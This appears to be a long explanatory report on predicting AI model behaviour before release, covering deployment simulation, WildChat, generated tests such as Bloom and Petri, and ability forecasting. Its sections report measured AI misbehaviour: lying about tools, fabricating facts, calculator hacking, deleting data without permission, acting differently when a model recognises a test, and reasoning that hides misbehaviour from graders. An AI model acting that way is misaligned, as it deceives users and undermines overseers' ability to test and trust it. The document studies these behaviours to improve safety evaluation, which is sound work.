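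Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which spans the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the others cover dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. With GPT-5.4, the rates in real use ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

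The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 after its release because they had improved the simulation in the meantime, but they did so before looking at the results.

### Predicting which way a rate will move

OpenAI's usual safety tests also contain real prompts, but staff select them because they made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these selected prompts with deployment simulation on nine categories of forbidden content over three changes of model, for a total of 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the selected prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27, the simulation was correct 20 times and the selected prompts 16 times.

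Testing on selected prompts can mislead, as it did for help with violent crime. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of such help in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation predicted a fall. But on the selected prompts, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. A model can get worse in the situations where its predecessors failed and still improve in ordinary conversations, which are far more common.

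The gap between 92% and 54% is weaker evidence than it seems, however. Three of the six mistakes by the selected prompts concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Saturation is a real weakness in a test, but without those three predictions the result is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Extremist replies are also very rare, and GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 amounts to about four replies in the roughly 200,000 conversations sampled from its period of use.

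### Predicting the rate itself

To score the predicted rates, Williams and colleagues use an error factor, which is the larger of the two ratios between the prediction and the actual rate:

$$\text{error factor} = \max\left(\frac{\text{predicted}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{predicted}}\right)$$

A perfect prediction has an error factor of 1. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, predictions of 15 and 6.7 both have an error factor of 1.5. The researchers first add half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero when a category has no cases.

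OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a median error factor of 1.5 for all the predictions. Many rates barely change from one model to the next, so a simple guess can have a similarly low error. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 also gives a median error factor of about 1.5.

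The researchers had planned to test statistically whether the simulation would beat this guess, and overall it did not. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. They had first calculated 0.20, before noticing that they had mistyped one of GPT-5.2's rates, which made the simple guess look worse.

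The table shows some of the best and worst predictions, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual | Error factor, simulation | Error factor, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 | 1.01 |
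| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation succeeded most clearly on lying about tools. The rate of lying tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. It failed worst on calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it had searched for something. The rate of calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation predicted that it would nearly disappear.

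Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered, beating a simple guess of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But looking only at those categories favours the simulation, because a guess of no change is bound to be wrong there, and nobody knows before a release which categories they will be.

A developer has only the forecast, so it is more useful to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. The forecasts implied at least a 1.5-fold change from GPT-5.2's actual rates in eight categories. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. In the other three (harassment, fabricating facts and calculator hacking), the simulation predicted a fall but the rate rose. A forecast of a large change is therefore worth investigating, but a predicted improvement is not yet reliable enough to justify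 less scrutiny.

The third step, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, has had only one real chance to succeed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later ran their search on a simulation of that release. GPT-5.1 did this more often than any other misaligned behaviour in the study, so the success is little evidence of how well the search would find something less common.

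### Unrealistic conditions and changed conversations

A prediction can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people's conversations have changed. Suppose the bank replays June's conversations in September, after raising its fees. If a customer's June message quotes the old fee and the search tool now returns the new one, X may appear to contradict the customer for no reason, which is an error caused by the simulation. If the bank also launches a new savings account in September, the error comes from changed conversations, because June's contain no questions about the account.

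To separate the two, Williams and colleagues let the new model replay its own conversations after its release. Write *r*(X→Y) for the rate of misbehaviour when X answers conversations from Y, and *r*(X) for X's rate in real use. Then

$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)} \times \frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}$$

The first ratio on the right has the same model and simulated conditions in its numerator and denominator, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. In the second ratio, the conversations come from the same period and only the conditions differ. The two errors can partly cancel, or fully cancel if one doubles the predicted rate and the other halves it.

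For GPT-5.4, unrealistic conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfectly realistic conditions, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the software serving real users. They have since fixed this. The finding is fairly encouraging, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

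For a typical category, rates varied more from week to week within a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation, but it still suggests that a test bank should replay last month's conversations rather than last year's.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, gives newer figures for the error from unrealistic conditions. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error factor was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Medians reveal little about rare large errors, though. The original method also had a median of 1.5, yet its estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. The method's main advantage over other safety tests is that its forecasts can be checked against real use, but OpenAI could not do this fairly for GPT-5.5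 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

The predicted and "actual" rates can agree and still both be wrong, because the same grader produces them and could overlook, say, half of all fabricated facts both times. For misaligned behaviour, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomes the move from difficult prompts to real traffic but objects to this reliance because it rewards models for hiding their intentions. The bank could find out how much its grader misses by having staff label a few hundred of the same replies.

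### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to simulate because a programming agent may read files, run code and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. The files have usually changed since the original task, and an untested model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 programming tasks by OpenAI staff. The second model could see the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool responses, and it had read-only access to the network. To test realism, another model compared a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time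 when it had all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

At least one prediction made with this approach has since held up. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions in programming tasks, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When staff began to use the model, monitoring showed an increase similar in size to the one predicted.

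### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than with real users. OpenAI reports that such evaluation awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests. Real prompts reduce this awareness because they lack the signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of many records came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model or doing homework. It gave the same label to 5.1% of simulated deployments and to 98.9% to 100% of ordinary tests, including SWE-bench and a mathematics exam. This shows that a model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it notices unprompted. However, in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested,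 compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 programming tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. The prompts were as real as before, so something else must have triggered the evaluation awareness. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected file changes can trigger it in both real use and simulations.

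Seriously unwanted actions occurred in 73 of these tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and in 34 with Astra, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, the drop was about 57%, so the awareness it could detect doesn't explain the improvement. But OpenAI could detect awareness only when the models put it into words, and it also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does.

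### Conversations missing from the sample

Deployment simulation needs conversations from an existing deployment, so it is little help in testing a bank's first chatbot. If the bank later lets the chatbot transfer money, the method can't show much about how the model would handle transfer requests, because the earlier conversations will contain few of them.

The sample also depends on whose conversations a company may use. The main study, like OpenAI's usage statistics, excludes business accounts, Codex and users who keep their data out of training. It also excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everything that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's predicted rates don't describe a bank's chatbot, for example. OpenAI removed names and other identifying details from the remaining conversations.

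Replaying a single reply also doesn't show what would have happened next, because no customer is there to answer X's questions. The conversation up to that point also contains only Y's replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their predictions. That may be true for harassment, which a grader can spot in one reply, but it is unlikely to be true for medical advice, where much depends on the model's follow-up questions and on what the patient decides.

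The method also misses most rare, serious failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A serious failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore still tests models with difficult prompts and has people try to provoke failures.

Finally, outsiders can't repeat any of this, because companies keep users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues all work at OpenAI, which developed the method, chose the categories and holds the data.

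### WildChat as a public substitute

Independent researchers can instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built by offering free access to ChatGPT. Users didn't need an account, but had to agree twice to the publication of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the project collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and scrambled the IP addresses, but they acknowledge that researchers might still be able to link conversations by the same person.

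People who accept free, anonymous access in exchange for their data are not typical users. Only 53% of the messages were in English, with Chinese and Russian the next most common languages, and more than 10% of users' messages were marked as toxic by at least one of two automatic filters. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing. That is about three times writing's recent share of ChatGPT use, though the categories differ somewhat. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring such collections, reports a cluster of people who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

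Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Although the conversations were two or three years old, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the experiment with five models and found that predictions were off by a factor of about 3 on average. With WildChat, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at about its real rate. But the errors varied widely, with 95% of predictions falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Some misbehaviours are thousands of times as common as others, so such predictions can separate the common from the rare, but they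 can't show whether a problem has doubled.

WildChat does far worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. They put the errors there at about 37 times those in other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. WildChat does worse on these categories because it consists mostly of short chats without tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting.

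Outside researchers usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader only raised the average error factor for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0, but it made predictions about concealed uncertainty roughly three times worse. It is also unclear whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, because all its conversations were with OpenAI models.

Newer public data would help but is hard to find. A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use changes over time, discards everything after August 2024 because of huge, irregular spikes in the number of conversations. The other large public set, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from two websites for trying out models and, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), has little information about who was writing or when.

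### WildBench and arena voting

Real conversations can also supply the items for an ordinary benchmark. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) draws 1,024 tasks from WildChat's million conversations. The researchers removed very short and very long requests, conversations of more than five turns, toxic conversations, near-duplicates and everything not in English. Three language models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. From the rest they drew 1,500 tasks in roughly the original mix of subjects, and people removed the nonsensical ones. WildChat's makers kept the chosen conversations out of the public release to prevent contamination.

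Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay is as long as the user asked. A grader uses the checklist either to score an answer from 1 to 10 or to compare it with answers from three reference models. Because graders tend to prefer long answers, a narrow win counts as a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

This kind of selection makes differences between models easier to detect. Suppose one model fails on 1% of customers' messages and another on 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the bank would need about 2,300 random messages for each model. If it picked hard messages on which the models fail 20% and 40% of the time, about 80 for each would be enough. But the bank couldn't tell from these higher rates how often customers will get a bad answer, and the model that does better on hard messages might not do better on ordinary ones, as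 happened with OpenAI's selected prompts.

Arena voting leaves both the questions and the judging to users. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known site, visitors type whatever they like, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are the two models' ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Voters know what they wanted, but a vote records only which answer someone liked better, and both answers may be wrong without the voter noticing. Lin and colleagues add that voting is slow and laborious and that the models don't all face the same questions.

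WildBench's comparisons correlate at 0.98 with Arena ratings for the leading models of 2024, so a fixed set of about a thousand tasks can nearly reproduce the results of mass voting. The choice of prompts still matters, since ArenaHard, which uses 500 prompts from the Arena itself, reached 0.91, and over 57% of its tasks are about programming. These correlations measure how well the benchmarks predict votes by the Arena's visitors, whose needs may differ from those of a bank's customers.

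| Method | Conversations | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Random recent ones | Language model | Rate of each misbehaviour |
| OpenAI's selected prompts | Ones where earlier models failed | Language model | Share of safe answers |
| WildBench | Hard requests in English | Language model with a checklist | Scores and a ranking |
| Arena voting | Whatever visitors type | The visitors | A ranking |

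A bank with a year of chatbot records could combine the first two approaches. It could replay 2,000 randomly chosen conversations with each candidate model to estimate how often customers would get a bad reply. It could also keep a separately scored set of hard conversations, such as those in which a fraudster was coaching the customer.

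## Generating test cases by machine

If the bank lets its chatbot transfer money, it will have no past conversations about transfers to replay. It could pay people to write some or have a language model do it. Staff would describe what they want to test, such as whether the chatbot sends money without checking who is asking. A model called the generator would turn their description into scenarios, such as a man who has just been emailed new bank details by someone posing as his landlord. A second model would play the customer and simulate the bank's computer system while the chatbot responds, and a grader would score the conversation. Questions with one right answer don't need a simulated customer, but the generator has to supply the answer.

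### Questions with right answers

An early version of this method used GPT-4 to write about 4,000 test items. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, treat the design of a test as a search for topics on which models do unexpectedly badly:

1. GPT-4 proposes five topics within a subject, such as Fordism within economics.
2. The researchers drop unimportant topics. In factual subjects, a topic stays only if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.
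3. GPT-4 writes 50 questions on each topic, with help that the tested models don't get. For factual questions it reads Wikipedia articles, and for mathematics it writes a program that calculates the answer.
4. A tested model answers the questions. GPT-4 sees its accuracy on each topic and uses this to propose harder ones.
5. After eight rounds, the software picks the topic with the highest overall value, and GPT-4 writes a larger set of questions on it.

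The value of a topic is

$$J = \text{novelty} + \text{difficulty} + 10 \times \text{separation}$$

Difficulty is the best model's error rate, and separation is the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' scores and the scores predicted from older benchmarks.

One run tries up to 2,000 questions and costs about $15. The best model got 44% of the generated history questions wrong, compared with 10% of MMLU's. Paid online workers found wrong reference answers in 6.7% of the generated history questions and about 5% of all generated questions, so these mistakes explain little of the higher error rate. The workers also rated the generated questions about as important as MMLU's. On multilingual questions, the best model got 11% of the generated questions wrong and 61% of the human-written ones, which contradicts Li and colleagues'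 claim that difficulty rose in every subject.

The search can find weaknesses that don't show up in a broad average. Google's Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 in economics but ranked 16 on Fordism. But because the method selects for surprising results, those results don't show how well a model does on economics in general.

*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that analyse scientific data. The generator plans a task, builds the data files and works out the answer. The same model then tries to solve the task several times. If it succeeds too often, or a judge finds the question ambiguous, the generator revises the task, for up to ten rounds. In one task, the agent had to find the number of original molecules in a sample, which it could do by counting distinct molecular barcodes. The revised version added sequencing errors to the barcodes, and the agent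 failed all three attempts because it counted the errors as extra molecules.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each generated 50 tasks in each of three fields. In computational biology, ten models averaged 79.8% on an existing human-written benchmark, 57.4% on Opus's tasks and 74.1% on Sol's. The evidence that the tasks are sound is weaker, because the same two models rated their quality. Even they rated the generated materials science tasks as harder to verify than the human-written ones (3.5 and 3.9 out of 5, against 4.8). Revising tasks until a model fails them may also select for tasks with wrong answer keys, as the first filter for Humanity's Last Exam probably did.

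### Behaviour in conversation

Flattery and deception have no answer key, so a test of them needs a conversation and a grader. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe Anthropic's tool for measuring how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. Researchers supply a definition and, if they like, some example conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. A model reads the definition and explains how the behaviour might appear.
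2. It writes scenarios, each with a situation, a user and instructions for the tested model.
3. A model plays the user and simulates any tools, until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A grader scores the behaviour from 1 to 10.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, including encouraging users' delusions and resisting shutdown. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, 19,200 in total. The main result is the share that scored at least 7. Designing and generating the four tests took only a few days.

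To check the grader, the researchers scored 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, although the researchers had already refined its instructions to correct earlier mistakes. They also secretly instructed models to behave oddly in ten different ways, and Bloom distinguished nine of these from the ordinary models. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often. These checks show that Bloom can detect a strong tendency. However, as with OpenAI's selected prompts, its rates aren't forecasts of real use.

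Petri, a related tool, covers many behaviours in less depth. A researcher writes a "seed", usually a paragraph describing a situation, and an auditor model improvises the conversation and can go back to try another approach. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports results from 181 seeds. Two auditor models each used every seed once, producing 362 conversations per tested model, and three graders scored every conversation. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri, says in its *Inspect Petri* documentation that a full run typically takes a few hours.

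Anthropic cautions that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because each score depends on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, a number that is "largely arbitrary". Adding 50 seeds about flattery would raise a model's average flattery score even if the model stayed the same.

### Why Petri and WildChat rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll found that Petri's invented scenarios about sabotage and deception rank models in almost the same order as everyday chats from WildChat, though the scenarios and chats have little in common. They had 15 models from four companies each answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published Petri results, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models came in the same order.

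Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well in dangerous situations, so the WildChat ranking would reflect a general tendency that matters for both. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, rather than the rare, serious failures it is meant to find. The agreement would then be little evidence about serious failures. The researchers don't know which explanation is right, but comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for serious behaviours alone, such as undermining oversight, would help to decide.

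Newer models tend to do better on both tests, which may also explain part of the correlation. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. They also worried that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so this doesn't rule out bias.

### How generated tests go wrong

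A model told to write varied test cases may not do so. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) told three models to vary the topic, length and style of texts for a translation test. In Bemba and Aymara, languages with little training data, 22.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts were highly repetitive, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude Opus 4's. Software can detect repetition by counting distinct words or comparing each text with its closest matches.

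Repeated situations are harder to spot when the wording differs. At one of Bloom's settings, 50 conversations come from only ten basic scenarios, with five versions of each. If results within a scenario correlate at 0.5, the 50 conversations provide about as much information as 17 independent ones (50 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

Generated tests can also favour the model that wrote them. Xu and colleagues had each of three models write texts in four languages with little training data and grade all three models' translations into English. The table shows the average ranks, where lower is better.

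| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. The bias was smaller when an independent program graded the translations, so both the writing and the grading probably contributed. In a separate experiment with chat prompts, Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but in English GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 ranks higher than the other models ranked it, about the same gap as in Bemba.

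*AutoSciBench* shows the opposite pattern. Averaged over the three fields, Sol beat Opus 4.8 by 77.5% to 62.3% on Opus's tasks, while Opus beat Sol by 82.3% to 78.9% on Sol's, probably because each generator kept revising its tasks until it failed them itself. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a programming benchmark, reports that only DeepSeek models wrote and checked its problems, but that the checking stage helped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3. Because it is hard to predict which models a generator or grader will favor, the bank should choose both from a company whose models it isn't considering.

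Wrong reference answers can often be detected when several strong models agree on a different answer. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes using language models to look for faulty tasks, and the makers of one benchmark confirmed 12 of the defects the models found. But a question with a correct reference answer can still be a poor test. One AutoBencher item asks for the probability of drawing an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, then an even number from 2, 4, 6 and 8. The reference answer, 1, is correct, but the question barely tests probability.

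Artificial scenarios can also trigger evaluation awareness. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured Petri's realism in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* by showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Petri conversation beside a real programming session and asking which was real. It chose Petri's 4.6% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised that rate to 32.8%, without significantly changing how often the tested model cheated on its task. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the rate reached only 19.3% even with real materials and a more detailed seed, because the situation itself looked like a test.

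Realism can also weaken a test. Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added a filter for implausible messages, which reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But the changes made some temptations so inconspicuous that models missed them, so those tests didn't show whether the models would have resisted. Models may also respond to the shape of a story rather than its facts. In Anthropic's first Petri tests, models sometimes reported their fictional employers for dumping clean water into the ocean.

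Finally, a varied set of generated test cases can still reflect the generator's biases about users. When Gupta and colleagues asked for political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried. A bank's generator might write every customer message with correct spelling and a complete account of the problem. This risk deserves attention because the medical trial's simulated patients poorly predicted which cases real people found hard. The bank could compare 100 generated messages with 100 customer emails for length, spelling, missing information and subject, and any subject found only in the emails would be a gap in the test.

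### Auditing a generated set by hand

Before relying on 1,000 generated items, the bank could audit them like this:

1. Decide what makes an item bad, such as a wrong or disputable answer, an impossible situation or a near-copy of another item.
2. Remove duplicates with software, and have a model from a different company flag suspicious items for repair.
3. Draw 100 of the remaining items at random.
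4. Have two people who know the work answer each item before seeing the reference, judge it separately and then settle their disagreements.
5. Calculate how many bad items the full set could still contain. If the limit is too high, change the generator's instructions, produce a new set and draw a new sample.

The fourth step needs people because models are imperfect judges of test items. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.32 to 0.67 between one person's ratings of 50 generated tasks and those of three language models. People can agree fairly consistently when the criterion is clear. In *Simulating Organized Group Behavior* (2026), two annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a generated question was reasonable and didn't give away its answer.

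If a share *p* of all items is bad, the chance of finding none in 100 is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If checkers find no bad items in a sample of 100, up to about 3% of the full set of 1,000, or 30 items, could still be bad. This limit rises with each bad item they find.

| Bad items in 100 | Upper limit for the full set |
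|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 10.2% |

Lowering the limit on the share of bad items to 1% would take a sample of 299 with none found bad. These figures also assume that the checkers notice every fault. If they notice only two thirds, up to 4.4% of items could be bad even when they find no faults in a sample of 100. Even if they notice every fault, a sample of 100 with ten items from each of ten uses could show no faults while up to 26% of the items in any one use are bad, so the bank should sample more heavily where mistakes are likely or serious.

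For conversations, the checkers also need to compare the grader's scores with their own and look for simulated customers who repeat themselves or forget their role. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends dropping or rerunning conversations in which the auditor failed, because the scores from those conversations don't reflect the tested model's behaviour.

Having two people each check 100 items at $25 per check would cost $5,000, while having people write 1,000 items at the earlier price of $250 each would cost $250,000. The bank should also read every item that either candidate model fails. If a model fails 50 of the 1,000, checking those twice would cost another $2,500. Reading the failed items would catch bad items that lowered the model's score, but not those where the model gave the same wrong answer as the generator.

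## Forecasting untested tasks and rare failures from a small test

Even with a language model writing the items, the bank can't test every request that customers might make. It also can't rule out a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations by running 1,000 of them. Statistical models can use the results of a small test to predict a model's success on untested tasks and to estimate how risky the worst of many future queries will be.

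### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", predicts success on a new question by comparing what the question requires with what the model can do. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover mental skills, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5+, and the 18 ratings together form the question's demand profile.

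Suppose the bank rates two of its own items. The question "What does a saver lose by closing this account early?", given with the relevant paragraph, might get a 1 for understanding text and a 0 for understanding other minds. The complaint "You people took 40 quid off me again" might get a 3 for understanding other minds, because the model has to infer what the customer thinks happened.

The procedure has four steps:

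1. A language model rates a large collection of existing questions, using a rubric with three example questions for each level. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with those that five people had agreed on.
2. The model under test answers all the questions.
3. For each scale, the evaluator plots the share of right answers against the demand level, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. The model's ability is the level at which a fitted curve crosses 50%.
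4. To predict results on new questions, the evaluator rates them with the same rubrics. A small program, trained on the model's earlier successes and failures, turns the ratings into a chance of success. It also uses a nineteenth number, which records how hard the question is to guess.

The curve resembles the one in item response theory, but ADeLe takes a question's difficulty from the rubric instead of estimating it from other models' answers. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test contained hundreds of copies of its hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. In Burden's example, the largest maze a system can solve reliably also does not depend on how many hard mazes the test contains.

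### How well the ratings predict new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the predictions on 15 models. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table compares ADeLe with two programs that predict success from the question's text. One is a language model further trained to do this, and the other uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings.

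| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no more accurate than the language model, but the program that uses them trains in four seconds on a laptop rather than 300 hours on a GPU. The ratings become more useful as the questions become less familiar, although their accuracy also falls, especially for models that reason at length before answering. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the figure drops from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Most current models reason like o1, so a bank choosing between them should expect a figure closer to 0.71.

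The predicted chances were also fairly accurate as percentages, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 points on average. The bank could use them to estimate the model's accuracy by rating 1,000 old customer messages that have no reference answers and averaging the predicted chances. The estimate for any single new use could be off by more than 4 points, since errors in opposite directions on different benchmarks may partly cancel in the average.

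Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after the work appeared in *Nature*, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting the performance of models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 version of the paper, the predictions for these two models have AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks. If the summary refers to those figures, 88% isn't the share of predictions that were correct, and it doesn't apply to new tasks. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so even a true accuracy of 88% should be compared with the 71% achieved by always predicting success.

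ADeLe assumes that its scales capture whatever makes a new task hard and that its original questions cover similar combinations of demands. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the drop on new benchmarks to gaps in that coverage. Only about 300 of their questions could be used to measure how well models understand other minds, an ability that a bank's complaints department needs constantly. The scales also leave out some causes of failure, such as a search tool that returns the wrong clause. And a model that can admit ignorance may still tend to guess. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on ADeLe to measure such tendencies.

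### Estimating abilities from many models' scores

A different approach starts from the scores of many models and works backwards to the abilities behind them. Kearns did this with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning problems. The aim was to find out what the scores measure, since a mathematics score may reflect mathematical ability, the size of the model or a quirk of the test's format. The "structured capabilities model" gives each of these a separate place:

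$$b_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{ik}\,c_{jk} + e_{ij}, \qquad c_{jk} = w_k \log n_j + r_{jk}$$

Here *b<sub>ij</sub>* is model *j*'s score on task *i*, after a transformation that allows for guessing and for scores leveling off near 100%. The score depends on several abilities *c<sub>jk</sub>*, each weighted by how much the task uses it (*λ<sub>ik</sub>*), plus an error *e<sub>ij</sub>* specific to that task. Each ability depends partly on the model's number of parameters, *n<sub>j</sub>*, and on everything else about the model, *r<sub>jk</sub>*.

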